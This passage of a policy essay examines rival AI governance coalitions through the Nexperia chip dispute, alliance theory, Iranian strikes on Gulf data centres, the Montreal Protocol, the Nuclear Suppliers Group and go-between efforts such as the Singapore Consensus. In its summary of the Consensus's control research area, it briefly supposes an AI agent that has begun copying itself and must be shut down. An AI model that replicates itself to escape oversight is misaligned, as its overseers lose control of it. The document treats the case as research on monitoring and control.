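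Membership is also less divided than the two lists suggest. Almost no country appears on both, but many belong to other bodies alongside members of the rival group. Science and Technology Daily cites a September report from CSIS that found many middle powers "joining everything". The newspaper has an obvious interest in that finding, but it fits what governments did in Geneva, where all 193 UN members took part in the same dialogue a week before the ceremony in Shanghai.

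The experts in Tanner and colleagues' account thought standards might split over AI agents. An agent that books freight or moves money needs an agreed way to prove whom it works for and what it may do. Suppose a port in Panama and a shipping company in Malaysia adopted incompatible systems for this, one American and one Chinese. If an agent misbehaved, investigators in Panama might be unable to read the records showing who had sent it. Incompatible systems would harm safety more directly than two separate lists of signatories, and they would be much harder to undo because companies would already have built them into their software.

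## The Nexperia dispute and how allies are drawn into escalation

A government that sides with Washington on technology gets better access to American chips and models, but it also gives America's rivals another target for retaliation. In October 2025 China stopped exports from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, and European carmakers ran short of parts. In 2026 Iran struck data centres in Gulf states that had chosen American AI. In both cases it is hard to tell how much of the danger came from siding with the United States and how much already existed.

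Political scientist Glenn Snyder's 1984 paper *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* gives the standard account of this problem. Each ally must decide how firmly to support the others. If it commits firmly, it risks entrapment, which means being drawn into an ally's dispute that it would not have chosen. If it hedges, it risks abandonment, because allies it has barely supported may do little for it in return. Firm support reassures an ally but can also convince the rival that it faces a hostile bloc, and calming the rival through conciliation worries the ally.

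West Germany faced both risks in the NATO missile dispute. It doubted that the United States would protect it without the missiles, but it would have been one of the first targets in a war if it hosted them.

Snyder thought the dilemma was milder in a world with two great powers, because each would defend its allies out of self-interest. AI also has two leading powers, but this is less reassuring to allies in a trade dispute. The United States can keep its promise to defend the Netherlands and still cut a Dutch company off from American technology.

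### How a Dutch chipmaker got caught

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes transistors and other simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. These chips have little to do with frontier models, but Nexperia's case shows how an American technology control can affect an ally. The Chinese company Wingtech took over Nexperia in 2019. Nexperia made many of its wafers in Europe and sent most of them to China to be made into finished chips, so neither half of the company could sell many chips without the other. One plant in Dongguan handled about 70 percent of its shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

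Nexperia's Chinese ownership had already caused it trouble. Britain had retroactively blocked the company's purchase of a chip factory in Wales, and in late 2023 its management asked the Dutch economics ministry for help gaining recognition as a Dutch company, as van Gerven recounts in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (2025). Managers drew up plans for an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock market listing. Zhang Xuezheng, who ran Nexperia and owned Wingtech, called the plans "unacceptable".

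The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in late 2024. On 12 June 2025, American officials told the Dutch that having the Chinese owner as chief executive was "problematic". According to minutes of the meeting, which a Dutch court later cited and ABC 17 News quotes, the CEO would almost certainly "have to be replaced to qualify for the exemption".

On 29 September the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, extending its restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by a company on the list. The rule covered Nexperia after a 60-day grace period. On 30 September the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), his order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year.

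A Dutch court suspended Zhang in a separate case brought by some of Nexperia's own board members. DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) reports that Zhang had ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, though it needed only about a third of that. The judges said this "bordered on recklessness" and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under a temporary administrator.

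China responded on 4 October, before the Dutch public had heard about the order. Its commerce ministry restricted exports of components that Nexperia and its subcontractors made in China (Evertiq, 2025). Nexperia's Chinese site made around 50 billion chips a year. Carmakers faced a shortage within weeks, because they can't finish a car if even a few cheap transistors are missing.

China also tightened its controls on rare-earth exports that month, which ABC 17 News links to Beijing's anger at the wider American restrictions. Rare earths go into the magnets in many electric motors, so such controls can hurt manufacturers in Germany or Japan, even though those countries' governments had no part in the American decision. China aimed the Nexperia ban more narrowly, at one company in an allied country.

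The dispute eased after Washington and Beijing reached a trade deal in which China promised to allow shipments of Nexperia's chips to resume. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, calling China's steps "a show of goodwill".

### What Washington asked for and what the Dutch chose

Karremans said it was "absolutely not the case that we acted under American pressure" (DutchNews.nl, 2025). Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* says the Dutch did act under American pressure, citing the American warnings. Jacobin's *The Dutch Confronted China. It Didn't Go Well* (2025) goes further and says the Dutch backed down as soon as the Trump administration changed its position.

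The Americans clearly put pressure on the Dutch, but that doesn't explain everything the Dutch did. The Americans wanted a new chief executive, and a court appointed one at the request of Nexperia's board members. The Dutch government denies any part in that decision in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Karremans issued his order for a different reason, to stop production and technology from leaving Europe. He told parliament that without it the company's European wafer production would soon have gone. Since 2023, long before the June meeting, the ministry had also been supporting plans to make Nexperia more independent.

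Still, the timing does not look like a coincidence, since Karremans acted one day after the American rule came out. He may have hoped to win Nexperia an exemption. But the rule could also have caused the Dutch intervention without anyone in Washington asking for it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's February 2026 ruling, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, describes signs that Zhang, the chief executive, had changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions" and curbed the powers of European managers. If so, the prospect of American sanctions led Zhang to take more control of Nexperia, and the Dutch then stepped in to stop him. An ally can therefore be drawn into a dispute even if it makes every decision itself.

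Karremans also said he deliberately did not tell the United States, China or his European allies in advance, according to Telecomlive's *Dutch minister defends Nexperia takeover amid chip supply strains* (2025). This supports his denial that he coordinated with Washington. It also means Germany, whose car industry is far larger than the Netherlands', had no say in a Dutch decision that put its factories at risk. He later conceded that he "could certainly have handled things differently".

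It is unclear whether the end of the dispute was a case of abandonment. The United States traded away the rule that had helped cause the dispute, in a negotiation that did not include the Dutch, and nine days later Karremans gave up his order too. But in the same negotiation China promised to resume Nexperia's shipments, so the United States did get something for its ally.

Dutch officials had been discussing an exemption with Washington since June without success. After China restricted rare earths, the United States gave way and suspended the whole rule within about six weeks. That concession is the more worrying point for a coalition that wants to use chip controls against China, because China can also negotiate from strength and seems to have done it better here.

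### One company becomes two

Wingtech did not get Nexperia back when Karremans suspended his order, because the Amsterdam court's measures stayed in force. The court found that a rift between the Chinese divisions and those in Europe and Southeast Asia had badly disrupted production. The Chinese side, which Nexperia's European managers no longer control, started looking for other sources of wafers in late 2025. By September 2026 it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain and resumed work in Dongguan.

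The legal fight has also grown. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that Nexperia is suing Wingtech, its own Chinese arm and Zhang. In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in Chinese courts, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refused. Wingtech replied that the order had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

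The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are now looking for investors, who might take a majority or a minority stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest, but the officials deny planning to divide the company (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*). The size of the stake could matter a great deal because a new majority owner from outside China would probably take Nexperia out of the Affiliates Rule's reach. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the rule's return only until 10 January 2027.

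Critics of blocs expect them to split technology into rival systems, and in this case one company's supply chain did split in two. But the conflict between Zhang and his European managers began well before the American rule, so the split might have happened anyway. The Netherlands was still willing to work with Washington afterward, and joined Pax Silica in June 2026.

### The argument that rivals will sabotage AI projects

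China responded to the Dutch with economic measures, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI could lead to physical attacks. The paper is by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

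In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team that is behind cannot damage the leader's project.

The argument implies that allies who host a coalition's computing power also become potential targets. Suppose an American company trains its most powerful model in Abu Dhabi, and Chinese leaders come to believe that the finished model would give the United States permanent military superiority. If cyberattacks failed to stop the project, they could consider a missile strike. Striking a data centre in Abu Dhabi would be extremely dangerous, but less so than striking one in Texas, which would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power. The Emirati government would suffer the damage for a project whose pace it did not set.

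Hendrycks and his colleagues present the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, and it could help safety if it persuaded both sides not to race. It might even make an agreement more attractive than trying to win. But nuclear deterrence rests on weapons that each side knows the other has, whereas a state planning sabotage would have to recognise a bid for dominance while it was under way. Nobody outside a company can easily tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one, so leaders might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and his colleagues also recommend that states strengthen their militaries and economies with AI, which a nervous rival could mistake for a bid for dominance that justifies sabotage.

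It is also unclear how much an attack would achieve. A company can save copies of a partly trained model in several countries and continue training elsewhere, so destroying one data centre might delay the project by a few months, although the chips would be harder to replace than the model. An attacker that was sure it was about to lose the race might still think the delay worthwhile.

### Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres

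On 1 March 2026, early in the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, starting fires and knocking out banking apps. Amazon's cloud division said that both had been "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sites.

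By August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent. One was an Iranian data centre that the United States hit in response. Iran had struck Amazon's site in Bahrain again on 21 July, saying that Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence.

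Cloud companies normally guard against the loss of a building by keeping copies of data in other buildings. In September, Amazon told customers that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its UAE zones (InfoQ, 2026, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*). The damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the system was designed to survive.

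Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) attributes the targeting to the Gulf states' choice of American AI. G42, the Emirati company that gave up Huawei equipment for American technology, became one of only two non-American companies on Iran's target list. The article adds that the American military used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, for intelligence work and to find targets in the war. Gulf governments had not openly endorsed the war and had privately signalled concerns about it.

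This comes close to entrapment in Snyder's sense, but AI was only part of the reason for the attacks. The Gulf states also host American bases, and Iran attacked their refineries, oil exports and tourist sites too. Iran would very probably have attacked these states even if they had no American data centres. G42's place on the list is better evidence that the choice of technology mattered, because G42 is not American and Iran had plenty of American companies to name.

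The attacks show that a government will bomb commercial data centres in a third country, and that cheap drones are enough to do it. Insurance cover has become expensive or hard to get as a result. The attacks don't confirm the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because Iran was already at war and gave Amazon's military work as its reason, with no suggestion that it was trying to stop the United States from building a dominant AI.

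The UAE still stayed close to Washington. Its chip deal went ahead in July, and in November it signed the San Francisco Declaration, as did Qatar. Perhaps Gulf leaders worry more about losing American protection and chips than about sharing America's enemies. Snyder's theory allows for this, since a government that fears abandonment will accept a good deal of entrapment.

### Whether firm commitments make members safer

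Defenders of a coalition can argue that alliances also restrain their leaders. NATO offered talks in 1979 partly because European governments needed the offer to justify the missiles at home. The Netherlands could have similar influence over AI policy. Every maker of the most advanced chips needs machines from the Dutch company ASML, so Washington can't fully control the supply of chipmaking equipment without Dutch help. But the Dutch failed to win an early exemption for Nexperia, which suggests that this leverage has not yet given them much say over American rules.

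The political scientist Michael Beckley has argued that entrapment is rare, in work on how seldom allies drag the United States into conflicts. The Dutch and the Emiratis had the reverse problem, because a superpower's policy exposed them to retaliation. A superpower can usually refuse to follow an ally into a dispute, but a country that depends on American chips and protection has less freedom to do so.

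The best reply is that the Dutch were vulnerable because they acted alone. China could punish one company without expecting Japan, South Korea and the rest of Europe to respond together. If a coalition had promised in advance to share supplies and retaliate jointly, it might have deterred China from banning Nexperia's chips. A University of Chicago thesis by Huang notes the view that an aggressor stands to lose more when its target has more allies, and describes how shallow, conditional pledges failed to deter Germany before the Second World War. On this reasoning, the Nexperia dispute is a poor test of the united coalition that Amodei wants.

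But Huang also cites research on "chain-ganging", in which unconditional promises pull allies into wars they don't want because each is afraid of being left alone. A joint promise to retaliate on the Netherlands' behalf could have committed Japan and South Korea to a trade war over a seizure that Karremans had kept secret even from his European allies. Members could reduce that risk by promising help only to governments that consult the others before they act, but China would then have an incentive to target any member that acted without consulting them.

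## The Montreal Protocol and the Nuclear Suppliers Group as open and closed clubs

A government that wants an AI bloc's supplies and protection also has to qualify for membership, and blocs differ greatly in whom they admit. Any country could join the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and eventually every member of the United Nations did. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which seven governments formed in 1975 to control nuclear exports, has 48 members, and India has been waiting to join since 2011.

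Economists would call both the Montreal Protocol and the Nuclear Suppliers Group clubs. Members of a club share the cost of something that benefits them all, and can exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves. According to *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), a club is stable only if no member would do better by leaving.

### How China and India joined the ozone treaty

A country outside the Montreal Protocol could have undone the members' work by taking over production that they had given up, so the treaty restricted trade with non-members. The original text of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could no longer export the chemicals to non-members. Members were later to ban imports of products containing the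 chemicals, such as refrigerators.

Countries could avoid these bans without joining the protocol if they followed its rules. According to a summary from the Global Atmosphere Division, a non-member would be exempt if it reported full compliance with the limits on production and trade, and supplied the data by March 1993. The members applied this exception to Colombia.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could also delay their cuts by ten years. China and India qualified but stayed out in 1987. Both expected to make many refrigerators, and they objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In June 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It would start with $160 million over three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined, and developing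 countries would hold half the seats on the committee that ran it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The trade ban had been in the treaty for three years without persuading China or India to join, so it was probably not enough by itself. Both had their own factories and huge home markets, which made them harder to threaten than a small importer. The ban may still have made the fund more attractive, since a country that stayed out risked losing export markets for its refrigerators.

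Complying with the Montreal Protocol was also cheap, because chemical companies were already developing substitutes. A government that agreed not to train a more powerful AI model might have no substitute for that model.

### Sellers inside, buyers outside

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how Kissinger, the US secretary of state, chose to respond with a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters instead of a large public conference. Countries that only bought nuclear technology had no say. French officials worried that these countries would see the group as a "cartel", and many later did.

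The Soviet Union was among the exporters at the talks. American officials assumed it had to take part, although it was not yet a major exporter. They worried that the Soviets would dislike being the only Communist government among American allies, and planned to tell them that Soviet allies could join later. East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined in 1976.

*A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) quotes an "understanding with the Soviets that we would keep our politics out". The United States and the Soviet Union also shared intelligence to stop South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. They could work together because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and the Soviet Union already regretted helping China with nuclear technology in the 1950s. This is further evidence that opposing blocs can cooperate, though this cooperation consisted of denying technology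 to others and did not require either superpower to limit itself.

India's exclusion mostly hurt its electricity supply. According to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*, the country was largely shut out of nuclear trade for 34 years, which held back its civilian programme and led it to develop most of its technology itself. It still built a nuclear arsenal and tested more weapons in 1998. When the group adopted its guidelines, the American official George Vest had warned that they would not prevent a country from developing the technology on its own.

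Exclusion was only one of the things holding India's reactors back. At the end of 2018, ten years after India regained access to nuclear imports, its state nuclear company's reactors made up 1.9 percent of the country's generating capacity, according to The India Forum (2019). The World Nuclear Association says that since 2010 India's law on liability for accidents has limited what foreign companies can supply.

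### The exemption for India and its consequences

In 1992 the NSG decided that its members could sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted international inspection of all their nuclear activities. The rule exempted the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised as nuclear powers. India was not one of them and would not open its weapons sites to inspection. Russia still went ahead with a reactor sale to India, claiming that a 1988 agreement allowed it, and in 2001 it also sent fuel.

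The United States then wanted to sell India reactors too, and hoped India would be a partner against China. American officials considered asking the NSG to set conditions for India to meet. Instead, according to Hibbs, the United States, France and Russia insisted on an exemption for India alone, without any criteria. They got it in September 2008, after the United States pressured the members that objected.

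China had wanted the group to treat countries equally, which many members took to mean that Pakistan, China's ally, should get the same consideration. In 2010 China revealed that it would sell Pakistan two more reactors and claimed, as Russia had, that an older agreement covered the sales. Pakistani officials had said in 2006 that China would wait to announce the sales until the American deal with India had been approved. China had evidently planned the sales already, so the exemption did not cause them, but it made them easier to defend.

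India has also failed to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The NSG decides by consensus, so China, which joined in 2004, can keep India out. By 2015 China had said it would not support India as long as the United States kept China out of a similar group that controls missile exports. China later demanded that India first join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* shows that India is still collecting statements of support.

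Including China in an AI club carries a risk, because a rival that joins a club can also obstruct it. But the NSG has not been a failure. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) says that the group's guidelines have become recognised as the global standard, so a closed club's rules can spread far beyond its members.

### What a small tariff can do

Nordhaus studied how large a tariff would persuade countries to join a climate club. Members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would gain by joining.

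With no tariff, no countries joined. When the carbon price was $25 a ton or less, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent was enough to bring in all or nearly all of them. At $50 a ton, the club needed a tariff of about 5 percent to achieve more than 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every country. At moderate tariffs, the $100 club achieved a lower average global carbon price than the $50 club, because so many countries chose to pay the tariff rather than join, and a small club's tariff does little harm to countries outside it.

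In one of his examples, the United States decides whether to join a club of the other rich countries, with a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, it would lose $1.2 billion a year by joining and gain $7 billion by staying out, because it would benefit from other countries' cuts. With a 4 percent tariff, it would gain $35.5 billion by joining and lose $8.6 billion by staying out. Most of the difference comes from the tariffs the United States could charge outsiders as a member.

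In Nordhaus's model, members profit from the penalties they impose, which is an important advantage over a ban on selling chips. A country that refuses to sell chips gives up revenue, so every member of an AI club would be tempted to let its own companies sell some.

Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate and that there is only one club to join. He considers a single club more natural for a climate treaty, and it keeps the calculation manageable, since 15 regions can form only 32,768 versions of one club but around a trillion combinations of several. The single-club assumption is wrong for AI, because Pax Silica and WAICO are both already recruiting.

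### The joining condition

Whether a country joins a club depends on four amounts:

- B, the benefit of membership
- P, the penalty it avoids by joining
- C, the cost of complying with the rules
- R, the value of the best outside offer it would have to give up

If the country joins, it gets B − C. If it stays out, it gets R − P. It should therefore join if B − C > R − P, which is the same as

B + P > C + R.

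Suppose a middle-income country is considering joining an AI club. Access to shared research and safety testing would be worth $4 billion a year to it, and complying with the club's safety rules would cost $6 billion. If there is no penalty for staying out and no other club, it stays out. The club then bans chip sales to outsiders, which would cost the country $5 billion a year. Joining is now worth $9 billion, counting the loss it avoids, so the country joins.

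Then a rival club opens. It sells the country chips that make up for half of its losses from the ban, reducing the ban's cost to $2.5 billion. It also offers loans and training worth a net $3 billion, on condition that the country stays out of the first club. Staying out is now the better choice, because 6 + 3 is more than 4 + 2.5.

| Situation (billions of dollars a year) | B + P | C + R | Joins the first club? |
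|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no rival | 4 + 0 = 4 | 6 + 0 = 6 | No |
| Chip ban, no rival | 4 + 5 = 9 | 6 + 0 = 6 | Yes |
| Chip ban, rival club, must choose one | 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 | 6 + 3 = 9 | No |
| Chip ban, rival club, may join both | 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 | 6 + 0 = 6 | Yes |

The rival weakens the penalty in two ways: it replaces some of what the first club withholds, and it adds an offer of its own. If the first club doubled the cost of its ban to $10 billion and the rival again made up for half, the two sides would only be equal, at $9 billion each. The first club could achieve the same by adding $2.5 billion to the benefits of membership, because a rival's chips don't reduce the value of what the club gives its members.

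When countries may belong to both clubs, joining the first doesn't mean giving up the rival's offer, so R is zero and the country joins. The State Department's August draft letter, which told governments that they could not be part of everything, would have moved them from the bottom row of the table to the one above it. The threat would make sense if WAICO offered very little. In this example, the country would still choose the first club if the rival's offer were worth less than $0.5 billion.

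The same condition helps explain the two older clubs. China and India had no rival ozone treaty to join. Nordhaus leaves payments between countries out of his model because bidding over them can break up a coalition, but nobody was bidding against the ozone fund. Buyers of nuclear technology also had few alternatives while both superpowers enforced the NSG's rules. India's position improved once Russia was willing to sell.

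An AI coalition without China would be like the NSG without the Soviet Union, because the rival supplier would be free to sell to everyone the coalition refused. This hardly matters yet for chips, since Huawei can replace very little of what a ban withholds, but it matters a great deal for models because anyone can download Chinese ones.

### Certifying countries instead of choosing allies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a club open in principle to any country. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries whose laws met them and whose regulators could enforce them. In one version, a country would need to license companies that train models using more than a trillion trillion calculations, as well as data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The standards would cover only civilian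 AI.

Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made with AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The organisation could make these bans a condition of certification. Enforcement would then be the default, whereas under most treaties a government has to make an effort to enforce the rules.

The proposal also has a rough equivalent of the ozone fund. A country that couldn't afford its own AI regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. Countries with advanced AI companies would inspect those companies themselves, which would make it harder for rivals to learn the companies' secrets.

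Trager and colleagues borrow much of this from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations body, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. China applies ICAO's standards too, recognising a foreign pilot's licence only if it meets them. So a test of safety practice can work between countries with very different political systems.

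AI would be harder to police than airlines, because customs officers can identify a plane but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and say export controls would have to develop further.

A bigger problem for bringing in China is that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips. Governments could still refuse to sell to a certified country for other reasons, as they do now. If China met every standard and still couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips, it would have much less reason to join. The import ban would still give China a strong incentive, because it exports so much. But China could retaliate, as it did against the Dutch within days, and the certified countries would have to endure that for as long as China held out.

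Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start without waiting for everyone, partly because the prospect of it doing so might make a wider agreement easier. This is a milder form of negotiating from strength, and it depends on the small group writing rules that the others could accept later.

### Can a test of regime type admit China?

Amodei also wants his coalition to grow by welcoming countries "prepared to meet the coalition's standards", with every member keeping full authority over its own affairs. He is promising outsiders an accession path, but he has not published the conditions for joining or said who would decide whether a country had met them.

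According to Hibbs, the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which China wanted to join, decided early on that clear admission criteria would not be practicable. They later let in Brazil, Ukraine and South Korea without making them give up their offensive missiles, while the United States kept China out, citing Chinese missile sales to North Korea and Pakistan. Discretion allows a club to reject a country that would meet the rules only on paper, but it also gives a rival good reason to think that no reform will ever be enough.

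If the standard were democracy itself, China could join only by ceasing to be a one-party state. For the people making that decision, the cost of complying, C, would include their own power and perhaps their safety, and no realistic amount of chips or trade could make up for it. A strict test of regime type could therefore admit only a future democratic China, and the dangers from AI may well arrive before then.

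Amodei's condition is that members reject AI-powered repression, which an autocratic government could in theory do without holding elections. A coalition could turn part of this condition into specific rules, such as a ban on fully autonomous weapons in policing, and China might accept some of them. But given how the Communist Party governs, a rule against using AI for mass political surveillance would come close to a test of regime type.

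A test of safety practice would require much less. China would have to make its companies test their most capable models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, protect the models from theft and report serious accidents. These rules would cost money and slow some releases, but they would not threaten the Party's hold on power. China already regulates AI, and 17 of its companies have signed safety commitments, so it might well pass.

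Supporters of a coalition of democracies have two good replies. The first is that a dictatorship can fake compliance more easily without a free press or independent courts to expose it, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of a treaty it had signed. But that is a reason to demand stronger inspections of dictatorships, and democracies would still need inspections to show that they comply. The second reply, which is harder to answer, is that if the main danger is AI making a dictatorship militarily dominant, careful testing of its models doesn't reduce that danger, and rewarding its good safety practice with chips would increase it.

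A coalition could respond by separating the two kinds of membership. Democracies could share chips and military technology among themselves, while a wider club with its own process for joining set safety rules for everyone, including China. The wider club would need to offer members something other than chips and military technology. It could share safety research, recognise each member's tests so that companies didn't have to repeat them, and give China a vote on the standards. It might also have to promise not to tighten chip controls further on countries that kept the rules. Amodei would probably oppose that promise, since he wants to expand the controls.

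## Singapore, Kazakhstan and the UN as go-betweens

A safety club that included both the United States and China would need a go-between. Several states and organisations between the two camps have offered to act as one, but hosting a meeting is much easier than changing what the participants do afterwards. A go-between makes a difference if a rival shares a result, starts a project or accepts a rule that it otherwise would not have. By that standard, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the UN have not yet matched the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a Cold War research institute outside Vienna, and even that institute lost its US government funding when US-Soviet relations worsened.

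### A Cold War institute near Vienna

In October 1972, organisations from twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in neutral Austria. Its researchers would study problems shared by all industrial countries, such as pollution and traffic. President Johnson's officials, who had proposed the institute six years earlier, hoped contact with the West would soften the Soviet system. Soviet officials wanted to learn modern management methods.

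The hardest problem was East Germany, which most Western governments did not recognise. McDonald (1998), in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, blames this dispute for the Soviets' absence from a planning meeting in 1968. The negotiators had scientific organisations join instead of governments, so no Western government had to sign an agreement with East Germany. They also agreed that an American would direct the institute, a Soviet would chair its council, each superpower would pay a third of the budget, and either East or West could block major decisions. The institute avoided military subjects and did no confidential research, which limited the risk of espionage.

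The institute's scientists worked on energy, farming, forestry, air pollution and population, largely without government interference. An American demographer and a Russian mathematician who met there in 1981 wrote at least 13 papers together. McDonald considers the institute a success but found little evidence that what its researchers learned about each other's countries reached policymakers. Its best-known effect on policy came after the Cold War, when European governments used its computer model of acid rain to negotiate a 1994 agreement on sulphur emissions.

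The Reagan administration first tried to end American funding for the institute in 1981, citing other priorities, poor research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity. Congress restored the money. That same year a British magazine accused a Soviet official at the institute of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it but resigned. The administration then added national security to its reasons, and in March 1982 the president's science adviser wrote that staying would be inappropriate given American displeasure over martial law in Poland. Some people who know the classified evidence of Soviet misuse think it justified the withdrawal, while others call it an embarrassment to American intelligence.

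The institute survived because its American member was a private body. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the membership in January 1983 and raised $1.15 million for that year, 57 percent of what the United States owed. Soviet leaders had also decided to leave, but the institute's Soviet chairman got them to reconsider, and the Soviet side paid its full $1.92 million. Britain's Royal Society left. The US government resumed full funding in 1992, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*.

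IIASA therefore made a difference, since most of its joint research would not have happened without it. But a government could cripple it for reasons unrelated to its work. A similar institute for AI would be wise to find private donors before it needs them.

### Research priorities from Singapore

In April 2025, Singapore invited more than 100 people from 11 countries to a conference on AI safety. They included researchers from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University. The participants then published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which groups the work they thought most important into three areas.

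- **Assessment:** measuring what a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm. Researchers might test whether a model helps novices more than a search engine would.
- **Development:** building models that do what their designers intend, including when someone tries to manipulate them.
- **Control:** watching a system after its release and stepping in if it misbehaves, for instance by shutting down an agent that has begun copying itself.

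Each area is meant to back up the others. If developers fail to make a model safe, testers may notice before its release, and if they miss the problem too, the people monitoring the model may still be able to stop it. The participants also argued that competitors could share some of this work, such as risk evaluations and methods of verification, without giving up much advantage.

The Singapore Consensus was a real achievement for a country of six million people. It shows that American and Chinese scientists can agree on what needs study, which removes one excuse for not cooperating. But they already agreed on much of this. Researchers at the leading companies were working in all three of its areas before the conference, so it is hard to name an experiment that exists because of it. It also set priorities without creating an institute to work on them, whereas IIASA began with a budget and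 within a few years had its own buildings, researchers and computers.

Singapore's practical work since then has mostly stayed within existing groups. Its safety institute helped lead joint tests of AI agents in 2025 for the international network, which does not include China. Singapore's red-teaming work with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is closer to the kind of work that a go-between could do and the US government can't. As a useful next step, an American and a Chinese team could run the same test on the same open-weight model in Singapore and publish any differences in their results. They would not have to share secrets, since anyone can download the model.

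### What Kazakhstan gained by joining both groups

Kazakhstan has instead joined both camps' organisations. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026, and three weeks later the country became a founding member of WAICO in Shanghai. At the conference there, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping and spoke before the UN secretary-general, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

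Kazakhstan needs technology from both the United States and China. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and the first opened late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. In June Kazakhstan signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia, for a group of data centres in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The AI minister says the site will have 100,000 advanced chips and cost $10 billion. The Chinese company 01.AI helped launch AlemLLM, one of Kazakhstan's national language models.

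Little of this clearly results from belonging to both groups. Kazakhstan was using American chips before it joined either, and the Ekibastuz agreements date from the month it joined Pax Silica, before it signed the WAICO agreement. Double membership has so far brought mostly status, along with attention from Washington, where officials drafted the August letter about choosing sides. The State Department had not sent the letter by 9 November, according to an opinion article in The Astana Times, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026). The Kazakh government had not commented publicly and was still working with both countries.

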